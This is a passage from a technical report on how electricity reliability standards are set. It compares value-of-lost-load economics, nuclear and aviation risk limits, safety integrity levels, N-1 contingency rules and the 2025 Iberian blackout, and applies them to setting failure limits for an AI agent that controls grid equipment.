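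A flat curve is normal, because a small step either way from the lowest point of a smooth cost curve changes the total very little. Ontario Hydro, a Canadian utility, found the same when it tested capacity reserves of 18% to 38%. It chose the more reliable end of the flat part because its model left out some risks, and because too little reserve costs customers more than slightly too much. The Australian panel put more weight on household bills. So even a full economic study only narrows the choice to a range, and someone has to pick the number by judgement.

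The AEMC Reliability Panel's *Rule Change Request to amend the reliability standard* (2026) asked the commission in April to write the new figure into the market's rules. The 0.002% standard applies until the end of June 2028 whatever the commission decides. A tighter interim limit, which ministers endorsed in 2020, ends at the same time. It is now used only to trigger an obligation on electricity retailers.

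### How much is a lost megawatt-hour worth?

Few customers can buy extra reliability, so it has no market price, and researchers usually survey customers to estimate what it is worth to them. For the British standard, the consultancy London Economics asked households and small businesses to choose between outages of different lengths, at different times and in different seasons. It used their choices to estimate how much they would pay to avoid an outage and how much compensation they would want to accept one.

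People asked for more compensation for an outage than they would pay to avoid one, as they usually do in such surveys. The UK government used the higher compensation figures in its final calculation that December, which by itself made the standard stricter. It reasoned that customers already have a reliable supply and feel that it belongs to them.

The target also depends on how officials average these values. Households put the value of a megawatt-hour lost during a winter peak at £10,290, and small businesses put it at £35,490. Officials weighted the two by electricity use, which gave small businesses a weight of about a quarter and produced an average of £16,950. They left out large industrial users, assuming these firms could respond to prices or sell their flexibility in the capacity market. Ofgem, the British energy regulator, proposed a price of £6,000 per megawatt-hour for involuntary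 disconnections, to be used in settling accounts between market participants. Ofgem had other aims, including limiting financial risk, but its figure would have allowed almost eight hours a year instead of three if used in the formula.

International estimates vary far more. A 2007 consultation by Ireland's SEM Committee lists survey estimates from about €250 per megawatt-hour in England to €50,000 in Australia. Ignoring exchange rates, the British formula would turn these into limits of nearly 190 hours and about one hour. Some of the spread comes from real differences, such as weather or advance warning to customers, but ACER (2024) reports that the estimation method alone can change the result fivefold.

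The formula can also be used in reverse to find the value of lost load that a conventional standard implies. By Stenclik's estimate, one day in ten years equals 0.1 to 0.3 shortfall hours a year when shortfalls are brief. At the British plant cost, that standard is justified only if a lost megawatt-hour is worth between about £157,000 and £472,000, or 9 to 28 times the British value of lost load. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Reconsidering Resource Adequacy, Part 1* (2010) similarly calls the American standard perhaps ten times stricter than its marginal benefits justify. It suggests that the standard suits planners and regulators, who have to answer for any shortage, better than consumers, who pay for the extra plants.

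### Weaknesses of both methods

A fixed convention like one day in ten years lets investors plan decades ahead and gives lobbyists little to argue about. But regulators can't tell from it when the target should change, whereas the economic formula gives a new target if power plants double in price or homes switch to electric heating.

The target can still become stricter or looser without anyone deciding to change it. A 1950s study covered about 254 peak hours a year, whereas a modern one covers all 8,760 and can find shortfalls on weekends or late in the evening. Counting more hours or adding new kinds of uncertainty makes the target harder to meet. Two planners who both use 0.1 days a year can therefore require different amounts of capacity for the same grid.

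Long use is weak evidence that the number is right, because customers rarely experience the kind of failure it limits. In Australia, network problems cause more than 99% of the outages customers experience. ACER's *€11 billion spent EU-wide on fragmented electricity security-of-supply support in 2024* (2025) reports that Europeans lost power for just under two hours on average in 2024, and never because of inadequate supply. If planners had spent decades using one day in five years, or one day in twenty years, most customers would probably not have noticed.

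The economic method's reasoning is open to inspection, but it depends on a value for lost electricity that researchers can't estimate precisely. It also normally values every lost megawatt-hour equally, which understates the harm from long outages. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of shortfall hours fall in short outages, where lost electricity is valued at £17,000 per megawatt-hour, and 20% fall in long winter outages, where the value is ten times as high. A survey about ordinary power cuts would miss the higher value. Including it raises the average to £47,600 and reduces the permitted shortfall from almost three hours to one.

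*Exploring Reliability Standard Metrics in a Net Zero Transition* (2023), which consultants wrote for the British energy department (DESNZ), examines possible remedies. The consultants found good arguments for adding other limits to the three-hour standard, which was still in use, but no established method for calculating more than one limit at a time. In one scenario, adding a three-hour limit on the average length of a shortfall required another 7 gigawatts of capacity by 2034, at a cost of £343 million that year. The consultants had taken this second limit from conditions in 2025, so it had no economic basis of its own.

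The Australian panel's standard excludes outages caused by extreme weather damage or sudden threats to the grid's security. For very rare but severe shortages, the panel points to tools other than the standard, such as a strategic reserve of power plants outside the market.

### Choosing a number for an AI controller

The standards of one day in ten years and three hours a year, like the Texas limits, cover only supply shortages, so a convention for AI controllers would need its own record of failures. The closest comparison is the existing control room, with its human operators and fixed automation. Grid companies would have to count how often mistakes there disconnect customers, and for how long, using the definitions they will apply to the agent. They would also have to fix the test conditions, since someone could otherwise loosen the limit by choosing easier tests. "No worse than the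 present control room" would then be a defensible starting point, though it would not prove that the present failure rate is acceptable.

An economic limit would replace the cost of a power plant with the cost of making the agent safer. The operator would keep adding safeguards as long as:

reduction in harmful failures per year × average damage per failure > yearly cost of the safeguard

Suppose an agent causes 0.1 harmful failures a year, each of which leaves 1,000 megawatt-hours of demand unserved. At £17,000 per megawatt-hour, each failure costs £17 million. An independent check that costs £200,000 a year and cuts the rate to 0.02 would be worth buying, because it would avoid £1.36 million of damage a year. A second check that costs £400,000 a year and cuts the rate to 0.01 would not, because it would avoid only £170,000. The target would therefore be 0.02 failures a year, or one every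 50 years.

Now suppose that one failure in a hundred spreads into a blackout that leaves 200,000 megawatt-hours of demand unserved. That blackout costs £3.4 billion, which raises the average damage per failure to about £51 million. The second check now avoids about £508,000 of damage a year and is worth buying, so the limit falls to 0.01 failures a year, or one every 100 years.

To use this method, a grid company would need to know how much each safeguard reduces the failure rate, which is much harder to establish than the price of a gas turbine. It would also need outage values for sudden blackouts, since customers who receive no warning can't prepare as they might for a rotating outage. It would need to treat deaths separately, as industries that base targets on the risk of death do. In this example, though, the decision about the second check depends on the one-in-a-hundred chance that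 a failure spreads. Engineers would have to estimate that chance by simulating the agent's wrong commands on a grid already under stress, because customer surveys can't measure it.

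## How nuclear, aviation and process safety tie permitted rates to severity

Engineers in the nuclear, aviation and chemical industries usually sort failures by how much harm each could do, and set stricter limits on how often the more harmful ones may happen. A grid company could do the same for an AI agent, with one limit for wrong actions that cut off a village and a much stricter one for wrong actions that black out a region, though it would still have to decide how much stricter the second limit should be.

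### Frequency-severity curves

In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed judging reactors by how often they might have accidents of each size. As Griesmeyer and Okrent describe in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, he measured an accident by the radioactive iodine it would release, plotted that amount against the accident's expected frequency, and drew a line that no accident should cross. Overall, he wanted fewer than 0.01 premature deaths per reactor per year.

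Both axes of such a graph are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the value by ten. A straight sloping line then has the formula:

permitted frequency = k ÷ (size of accident)^s

The constant k sets how strict the line is overall, and s sets how steeply it falls.

| Size of accident, compared with a small one | How much rarer it must be if s = 1 | How much rarer it must be if s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
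| 10 times | 10 times | 32 times |
| 100 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 1,000 times | 1,000 times | 32,000 times |

If the slope s is 1, frequency times size is the same everywhere on the line, so one large accident counts as much as many small ones with the same total release. If s is higher, large accidents must contribute less expected harm than small ones, a requirement called risk aversion. Farmer's line had a slope of 1.5, so an accident 100 times as large could contribute only a tenth as much expected harm. Later British papers changed the slope to 1, which removed the risk aversion.

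In 1980, the committee that advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on reactor safety took a position in between, proposing a risk-aversion coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths to encourage designers to reduce the potential for catastrophe. If this coefficient is an exponent, as it usually is in such formulas, an accident that kills 100 people counts as about 250 deaths.

Griesmeyer and Okrent also report that Bowen, a British author, opposed a lower frequency limit for disasters because it would be hard to show that a plant met it, and perhaps hard to meet at all. He preferred to keep the same limit and demand more confidence, say 99%, that the plant was within it. He argued that after a large accident it would be hard to tell bad luck from a badly wrong risk analysis. His objection applies strongly to AI agents, because a new agent has so little operating history that the analysis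 could well be wrong.

Lindell warns in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities* that people sometimes confuse frequency-severity lines with probability distributions. Farmer's line limits the frequency of each accident separately. If a plant has 50 possible accidents of similar size, all just under the line, together they can happen almost 50 times as often as the line seems to allow. Farmer expected only a few accidents to come close to the line.

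In 1978, a Canadian working group proposed a stricter method of adding up the frequencies of all accidents in the same range of radiation dose and limiting the total. It also capped the credit that designers could claim for safety systems by requiring them to assume that these systems would be unavailable at least one time in 1,000, even if they estimated a lower figure. A grid company could apply a similar cap to an AI agent whose developer claims a failure rate of one in a million.

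### The American nuclear safety goals

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the NRC began to write down how safe a reactor should be. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* traces the result, a 1986 policy with two numerical goals:

- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
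- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

Guidance for new reactor types turns these goals into yearly risks of one in 2 million for early death and one in 500,000 for fatal cancer. The implied background risks are 1,000 times higher, at one in 2,000 for accidents and one in 500 for cancer.

Checking a plant against the health goals requires modelling wind, evacuation and radiation doses, so for everyday decisions the NRC uses two simpler figures for the plant itself. Damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large release of radiation before people nearby can evacuate should happen less than once in 100,000 years.

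NRC staff derived the release figure from the goal for early deaths, using existing risk studies. The goal is met if such a release happens once in 100,000 years and the average person within a mile has no more than a 5% chance of dying from it. The advisory committee had proposed the core damage figure in 1980, before the goals were set. The industry's trade group had also suggested it, reasoning that accidents as serious as Three Mile Island should be decades apart across all reactors. With 300 reactors, a yearly chance of one in 10,000 per reactor means an average of one accident every 33 years. The NRC left this figure out of the 1986 policy but adopted it as a benchmark in 1990.

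The advisory committee doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that core damage was much rarer than once in 10,000 years, because earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures complicate the estimate. So besides limiting core damage, it wanted a separate limit on how often that damage would lead to a release. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be one limit on wrong commands and another on the share of them that get past the safeguards.

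The NRC also proposed limiting "large releases" to one in a million years before it had defined the term. Its staff gave up on a definition in 1993, after concluding that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals. A limit on "major blackouts" could run into the same problem if regulators choose the number before they define the event.

### One in a billion per flight hour

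Aviation's best-known safety figure comes from the certification of Concorde and the British rules that followed. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how British regulators arrived at it:

1. In the 1960s, they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours.
2. They estimated that aircraft systems caused about 10% of these accidents, so the limit for all systems together was one per 10 million hours.
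3. Checking that total for every aircraft was impractical. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and divided the limit equally among them.

The resulting limit is one occurrence per billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure condition. The accident rate used to derive it came from experience, but the 10% share of accidents attributed to aircraft systems was a rough estimate, and the count of 100 catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft was an assumption. The FAA has kept the limit because aircraft designed under the whole method have had an acceptable safety record.

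| Class | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 or less |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million or less |
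| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion or less |

From "minor" onward, each class has to be 100 times rarer than the one before. The FAA describes a catastrophic condition as one that nobody expects to occur in the lifetime of all aircraft of that type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 75,000 hours, a condition at the limit of one in a billion per hour would occur 0.075 times on average, which fits that description. But if there really were 100 such conditions, all at the limit, the fleet would have seven or eight catastrophic accidents on average.

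The FAA requires more than a low calculated probability of failure to approve an aircraft design. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is, and the FAA counts several failures with a common cause as one. If experience shows that a catastrophic condition can occur, an applicant cannot dismiss that evidence with a calculated probability of one in a billion.

The FAA also limits hidden faults that could contribute to a serious accident. If designers can't eliminate such a fault, they can meet the rule by keeping its hourly rate, multiplied by the number of hours it can stay hidden, to no more than 1 in 1,000. Under the same limit, an AI agent that develops 0.00001 hidden faults per hour would need a test at least every 100 hours, or about every four days.

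### Safety integrity levels

Chemical plants, refineries and many other industrial sites use a standard called IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* explains that the standard requires engineers to specify what the safety system must do and how likely it must be to do it. They express that likelihood as one of four safety integrity levels.

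The IEC, the international body that publishes the standard, sets separate targets for systems that rarely have to act and those that act often or continuously. The equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs divides the two at one demand a year and gives the bands for rare demands. The hourly bands for levels 1 to 3 below come from Pilz's *IEC 62061*, a page on the related standard for machinery. Level 4 in IEC 61508 continues the same pattern.

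| Level | Probability of failure per demand (up to one demand a year) | Probability of dangerous failure per hour (more than one demand a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

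A year has 8,760 hours, or roughly 10,000, so the two columns describe similar yearly risks for a system that has to act about once a year.

The level doesn't measure severity directly. Severity comes in earlier, when engineers decide how often they can tolerate the accident:

permitted probability of failure per demand = tolerable accidents per year ÷ demands per year

Suppose the pressure in a tank gets too high once every ten years, and the company can tolerate an explosion once in 5,000 years. The safety system may fail on at most 0.0002 ÷ 0.1 = 0.002 of demands, which is level 2. If an explosion would reach a nearby school, the company might tolerate it only once in 50,000 years, and the safety system would need to meet level 3.

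The AI agent from the earlier example, which faces 12 overloads a year and misses 1% of them, belongs in the hourly column, with a failure rate of about 1.4 per 100,000 hours. If each missed overload counts as a dangerous failure, the agent falls just short of even level 1. Someone who used the wrong column might have thought its 99% success rate was good enough for level 2.

### British limits on tolerable risk

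Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace risks by sorting them into three regions. The idea comes from the nuclear industry, and HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended it to other industries. That document treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for workers, or one in 10,000 for the public, as intolerable in most circumstances, and a risk below one in a million as "broadly acceptable". Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, still treats the concept as central to its decisions.

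HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major accident hazards, sets out what a company must do in each region. If a risk is intolerable, the company must reduce it almost regardless of cost. In the middle region, it must show that the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), with more detailed evidence for higher risks. If the risk is broadly acceptable, following established good practice may be enough, provided the practice is up to date and relevant to the operation.

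Under British law, a safety measure is reasonably practicable unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This is stricter than the cost-based method for choosing electricity targets, which would reject a safeguard that costs £400,000 a year and prevents £170,000 of harm. If the harm consisted of deaths and injuries, a British company that wanted to leave out the safeguard would have to argue that a cost about 2.4 times the harm prevented was grossly disproportionate, and it might lose.

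A fixed limit gives a company no reason to improve once it has met the number, whereas the British duty to reduce risk applies down to very low risks. That duty would suit AI agents, because better safeguards may become available each year. But so few agents run grids that companies would find it hard to rely on established good practice, and they might need a detailed case even for a low risk.

### Software errors and learned models

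Aviation and industrial safety rules apply their failure rates mainly to hardware. The FAA defines a failure as a part no longer working as intended. It doesn't count an error, such as a design mistake, as a failure, although an error can cause one. Pilz likewise describes its hourly bands as limits on random hardware failures. So when an aircraft maker calculates a probability of one in a billion per hour, that figure doesn't measure how often its software makes mistakes.

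For software and other complex systems, the FAA accepts that engineers may be unable to test every possible state. It relies on "development assurance", a planned process for finding and correcting mistakes in the requirements, the design and the finished system. The more severe the possible consequences, the more rigorous this process must be. The FAA also doesn't expect numerical probabilities for errors by crew or maintenance staff, because it considers them infeasible to calculate.

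An AI agent can make a harmful choice while all its hardware works. By the FAA's definitions, this looks more like a design error than a random failure. Aviation deals with design errors through development assurance, in which engineers check a design against complete and correct requirements. This is hard to apply to an AI agent, because engineers can trace a line of conventional code to a written requirement but usually can't do that for the millions or billions of weights in a learned model. A grid company that copied only aviation's failure rates would leave out development assurance, and it would need a new version of it for agents.

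Researchers have started to adapt these methods to AI. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) notes that the field has no agreed definition of failure and calls for standard categories with severity classes. It would also require developers to document every change to an agent's model, instructions or tools and retest the affected parts, because earlier evidence may no longer be valid. Aircraft designs change slowly enough to build up millions of flight hours, but a developer might update an agent several times a year.

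In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) propose weighting each violation of a safety constraint at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to its severity. They base an agent's safety score on the probability of a violation multiplied by the average severity of violations. They leave this score out of the agent's overall reliability average so that good performance elsewhere can't hide rare disasters.

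The paper's severity weights still span a much narrower range than aviation's. Four low-severity violations count as much as one high-severity violation, whereas the FAA requires catastrophic conditions to be a million times rarer than minor ones. The weights may work for comparing office agents, but on a grid, four brief local outages would count as much as a regional blackout. The paper also gives the level 4 limit as one failure in 100,000, but that is the lower edge of the band, and the limit is one in 10,000.

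### Can a grid borrow these limits?

Power outages usually kill people indirectly, through cold, heat, traffic accidents or medical equipment that stops working. Suppose an AI agent causes a winter blackout that affects a million people, each of whom has a one-in-100,000 chance of dying as a result. These invented figures give an average of ten deaths. The industries' limits would permit this blackout at very different rates.

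| Limit | How often it would permit the blackout |
|---|---|
| British intolerable risk for the public (1 in 10,000 a year) | 10 times a year |
| British broadly acceptable risk (1 in 1 million a year) | Once in 10 years |
| US nuclear goal for early death (1 in 2 million a year) | Once in 20 years |
| Aviation limit for a catastrophic condition (1 in 1 billion per hour) | Once in 114,000 years |

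The first three limit the risk to one person. They allow frequent blackouts because a blackout spreads a small risk over many people. HSE has separate criteria for societal risk, which covers accidents that could kill many people at once, and a grid would need something similar. Existing grids fall far short of aviation's limit. That limit also puts every accident with two or more deaths in the same class, so it would treat a blackout that killed ten people the same as one that killed 10,000.

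Much of the harm from a blackout is also economic, but the US nuclear goals don't cover economic losses such as contaminated land or damaged property. The NRC's staff acknowledged after Chernobyl that such losses can be a major effect of an accident. The NRC considered adding them in 2000 and again after the Fukushima accident of 2011, but decided against it both times. In 1981, the reactor company General Atomic proposed a limit line for property damage with a slope of 1. The line was consistent with what insurers would then cover, about $300 million for an accident expected once in 100,000 years.

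Safety integrity levels have a different weakness when applied to a grid. A chemical plant's safety system can usually shut the plant down and leave it safe. But disconnecting customers to save the rest of a grid, even if it works, causes some of the harm that the failure-rate limit is meant to prevent.

Farmer's approach is easier to adapt because he measured accidents by a quantity that engineers could calculate. For a grid, that could be the energy that customers go without. Suppose a regulator allows an agent to cause a 50-megawatt-hour outage once in ten years. With a slope of 1, the limit for a 50,000-megawatt-hour outage would be once in 10,000 years. With a slope of 1.5, it would be about once in 316,000 years.

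A slope of 1 matches the usual practice of giving every lost megawatt-hour the same value. A steeper slope fits Stenclik's point that damage grows faster than the size and length of an outage. For large blackouts, the choice between these slopes changes the limit more than 30-fold, and regulators would have to choose with little data on how the damage grows.

Unserved energy also doesn't account for the weather, much as Farmer's line didn't account for how many people lived near the reactor. Regulators could correct for this by giving more weight to energy lost in extreme weather, or by sorting blackouts into classes.

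Power grids have no agreed set of severity classes. CAISO's threshold for a serious cascade includes the loss of 1,000 megawatts of demand, while Texas limits supply shortages to 12 hours. A 900-megawatt blackout that lasted two days would fall below CAISO's demand threshold but exceed the Texas time limit.

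## Contingency criteria and the loss or wrong action of a controller

Farmer's line and aviation's severity classes both limit how often something may fail. Grid operators usually start instead by listing what could suddenly go wrong, and they run the grid so that it would survive any single event on the list, whether it happens every month or once a century. A grid company could add an AI agent's worst mistake to the list and check that the grid would survive it before trying to estimate how likely it is.

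### Surviving any single loss

A contingency is a sudden loss or malfunction of equipment that planners or operators prepare for. Under the N-1 criterion, a grid with N elements in service must stay within its limits after losing any one of them. Control rooms apply it in four steps:

1. Engineers list the credible single losses, such as each large generator, line and transformer.
2. A program uses the latest measurements to calculate flows and voltages on the grid as it stands.
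3. The program removes the first item on the list, recalculates, puts it back and moves on to the next.
4. If any loss would overload a line, push a voltage out of range or make the grid unstable, operators act before it happens, usually by changing the output of power plants.

According to EPRI, such programs typically run every five or ten minutes, or when an event triggers them.

Suppose two parallel lines, each with a limit of 1,000 megawatts, carry power into a city. If each carries 600 megawatts, both are well within their limits. But if one trips, the other has to carry 1,200 megawatts and may trip too. So operators have to keep the combined flow at or below 1,000 megawatts, which leaves at least half the capacity unused on a normal day.

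Operators mostly test only single losses because the number of combinations grows so quickly. A grid with 1,000 elements has 1,000 possible single losses, 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. At a tenth of a second per simulation, one processor would take under two minutes for the single losses but about 14 hours for the pairs.

Grid operators apply the same logic to reserves. They keep enough spare generation ready to replace their area's most severe single loss, usually its largest power plant or import link. In North America, they have 15 minutes after such a loss to bring supply and demand back into balance. Operators in continental Europe size their fastest reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors.

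A grid that has survived one loss is weaker, and the next loss might start a cascade. Operators have to adjust flows and reserves until the grid could again survive any single loss. If the grid exceeds a limit that guards against cascades, North American rules give operators at most 30 minutes to get back within it. RC West has the same deadline for ending an insecure state. Engineers write N-1-1 for two losses with time to adjust in between, and N-2 for two losses at once.

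### Planned events and extreme events

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the continent's mandatory grid standards. One of them, TPL-001, specifies which failures a future grid must withstand in planners' simulations. NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval of Erratum* (2020) contains the text of version 5.1. Texas RE's *TPL-001-5.1 Implementation Plan* (2024) gives 1 July 2023 as the date that version became enforceable, with a separate timetable for fixing problems in category P5.

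| Category | What fails | May planners cut off other customers? |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Nothing | No |
| P1 | One generator, line, transformer, voltage-control device or pole of a direct-current line | No, apart from limited exceptions of up to 75 megawatts in the US |
| P2 | A line opens without a fault, or a fault occurs at a substation junction or inside a breaker | As P1 for the line; for most faults, no above 300 kilovolts and yes at lower voltages |
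| P3 | A generator, then another single element after operators have adjusted the grid | As P1 |
| P4 | A fault, plus a breaker that sticks | Mostly no above 300 kilovolts, yes at lower voltages |
| P5 | A fault, plus the failure of a protection component that has no backup | No above 300 kilovolts, yes at lower voltages |
| P6 | Two lines, transformers or similar elements, with adjustments in between | Yes |
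| P7 | Two circuits on the same towers, or both poles of a direct-current line | Yes |

In every category, the grid must stay stable, without cascading failures or uncontrolled breakup. Customers whose only supply runs through the failed element may lose power in any category except P0, so the last column covers only other customers. If a simulation shows that the grid would fail, planners need a corrective plan.

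Category P2 already covers one mistake an AI agent could make, which is opening a line that has no fault on it. The grid has to survive that with at most a small, planned loss of service to other customers. Category P5 sets a precedent for an automatic control that fails when it is needed.

TPL-001 also lists extreme events, such as wildfires, a successful cyber attack, and the loss of a whole substation, a major gas pipeline or every unit at a power station. Planners must simulate the worst of these, but the grid doesn't have to survive them. If a simulation ends in a cascade, planners have to evaluate ways to make the event less likely or less harmful, though the standard doesn't require them to build anything.

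The loss of two lines in sequence falls into P6 if operators have time to adjust the grid in between, and counts as an extreme event if they don't. If an agent wrongly opened one line and then another ten seconds later, operators would not have time to adjust the grid. The result would be an extreme event, which the grid is not required to survive, although it must survive the loss of the first line alone.

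### Yes-or-no rules and probabilities

N-1 gives a yes-or-no answer and ignores how likely each loss is. A probabilistic assessment multiplies the frequency of each event by the harm it would do, then adds up the results. With invented figures for a grid that has not yet been secured:

| Event | Frequency | Energy unserved each time (megawatt-hours) | Average per year (megawatt-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
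| Line A trips | Twice a year | 50 | 100 |
| Line B trips | Once in 100 years | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| A fire takes out lines C and D together | Once in 50 years | 200,000 | 4,000 |

An operator applying N-1 would give lines A and B equal attention, even though B carries ten times the risk, and would leave the fire off the list. A probabilistic assessment would put the fire first, but it needs believable estimates of frequency and harm for every event. N-1 needs neither, which is a large advantage when judging an AI agent with no track record.

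Even for conventional equipment, nobody has a reliable model of how often a grid that meets N-1 will still collapse. Bell, Bedford and colleagues (2020), in *Elicitation of Structured Expert Judgement*, tried asking experts instead. They drew an event tree that starts from a grid already experiencing low frequency, low voltage, overloaded lines or power oscillations, and branches according to whether the operator corrects the problem, whether a cascade follows and whether automatic load shedding stops it.

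Eleven experts, including network operators, protection specialists and a power station operator, spent a day and a half estimating the probability of each branch. They gave a best guess and a range, discussed the anonymised answers, and then answered again. The researchers also asked calibration questions about past incidents, whose answers the researchers already knew, and gave more weight to experts who had judged their own uncertainty well. The experts still disagreed widely on at least one question after discussion.

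The researchers kept the resulting probabilities confidential, so the exercise gives regulators a method but no public baseline figure. They reported that perhaps the most important judgement was how likely the system operator is to succeed in reducing stress on the grid. An AI agent that advises or replaces the operator would directly raise or lower that probability.

The tree had no branch starting with high voltage because the team knew of no major disturbance anywhere that had involved it. They added that high voltage could cause one indirectly by tripping generators, and five years later this happened.

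### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a 49-member expert panel to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarises the panel's final report, which attributes the blackout to many interacting factors and describes it as the first of its kind.

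The cause was voltage, which depends heavily on reactive power, the energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment in every cycle without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the local voltage, while lightly loaded lines produce it and raise the voltage. In the half hour before the collapse, operators damped two episodes of power oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines. Both steps also left lines more lightly loaded and voltages higher.

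Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence that followed, based on the panel's report:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 megawatts, and voltages rise |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz trip, disconnecting 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts trip across several regions |
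| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects |

Most Spanish renewable plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. When they generated less, they also absorbed less, so the voltage rose and tripped more plants, which then absorbed none. Operators also had shunt reactors that could absorb reactive power, but they had to switch them by hand and did not have time to connect them all. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a press briefing, reports that about 58% of the shunt reactor capacity was in use at 12:32.

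The grid had met the N-1 criterion in all the operators' coordination calculations that morning, according to Digital Substation. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), concluded that the accumulated circumstances "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". The whole sequence did exceed it, but a secure grid should easily have survived the first trip, which was 355 megawatts. The N-1 calculation removes one element and assumes that everything else stays connected unless the model predicts otherwise. In Spain, other plants shared the same rising voltage, and many had protection settings that didn't match the rules. Digital Substation counts at least ten trips that broke the requirements. In a simulation that used the required settings, those plants would have stayed connected.

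The grid lost a total of a little over 2,500 megawatts of generation in about 78 seconds, no more than Europe's fast reserves are meant to cover. But reserves replace missing power and can't by themselves lower a high voltage. Automatic load shedding also worked as intended, but it didn't stop the collapse because it was designed for low frequency. The panel's simulations showed that more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

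Europe's system for classifying incidents would have given little warning of the blackout. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a Spanish blog post that reprints part of the panel's report, explains that the earlier oscillations broke none of the system's criteria. Spanish voltages stayed more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, but a voltage violation counts only after 30 seconds. If operators had judged an AI agent by the same thresholds, it could have helped cause the blackout with no voltage violation recorded beforehand.

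### Rules for automatic control schemes

Grid companies already let some automatic systems take drastic action, such as tripping a power plant when a certain line fails. In North America, these are called remedial action schemes. One of them splits the western grid when the California–Oregon tie separates. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (2023), the text of standard PRC-012-2, is the closest precedent for an AI agent with authority over equipment, because it covers both a scheme that fails to act and one that acts when it shouldn't.

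If one component fails when the scheme needs to act, the grid must still perform as the planning standard requires for that event. This usually means duplicating sensors, communication links and logic, or providing another way to do the job. If one component malfunctions and sets off the scheme by mistake, the grid must remain stable, without cascading failures, and all flows and voltages must stay within their limits. The standard sets no failure rate for either case, and designers have to show that the grid would survive however unlikely the malfunction is.

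Schemes that can't cause or contribute to a cascade or a voltage collapse count as "limited impact" and are exempt from both tests. NERC accepts an existing western category as a starting point for this exemption. It covers local schemes whose failure would cause the loss of less than 300 megawatts of load and less than 1,000 megawatts of generation.

The rest of the standard deals with keeping the evidence up to date. A regional coordinator reviews each new scheme before it enters service and normally has four months to do so. Planners re-evaluate it at least every five years, and owners test it at least every six years, or every 12 for limited-impact schemes. When a scheme operates, or fails to, its owners have 120 days to analyse what happened.

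Changes to the logic need a new review unless they correct errors, but changing only a threshold, such as lowering a trigger from 500 to 450 megawatts, does not. Retraining an agent's model would presumably count as a change to its logic, since nobody could show that only one threshold had moved. A developer who updated the model three times a year could then spend the whole year under review. Grid companies would have to update agents less often or find a faster review that is just as strict.

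### An agent as an item on the contingency list

Engineers can apply the rules for remedial action schemes only if they know what a mistaken operation would do. A scheme that trips one plant can wrongly trip only that plant. An agent with authority over 50 breakers could leave them in more than a quadrillion combinations of open and closed, and could also operate them in different orders. Engineers can't simulate every possibility, so they have to restrict the agent's permissions until they can identify the worst combination and show that the grid would survive it.

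At least three failures of an agent belong on the list. Suppose it controls 1,000 megawatts of batteries:

| Contingency | What happens | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The agent stops while the batteries are discharging, and they drop to zero | 1,000 megawatts |
| Freezing | The agent repeats its last command for 20 minutes while evening demand rises by 50 megawatts a minute | 1,000 megawatts |
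| Worst permitted command | The agent switches the batteries from full discharge to full charge | 2,000 megawatts |

The size of the contingency when an agent is lost depends on what the batteries do when they lose contact with it. If they hold their last setting, the loss does less damage at first but may be harder to notice. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2023), a report by an IEEE PSRC working group, includes redundancy in case of failure and tests of the main risk scenarios among its criteria for accepting AI in the field.

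The third contingency sets a limit on the agent's authority:

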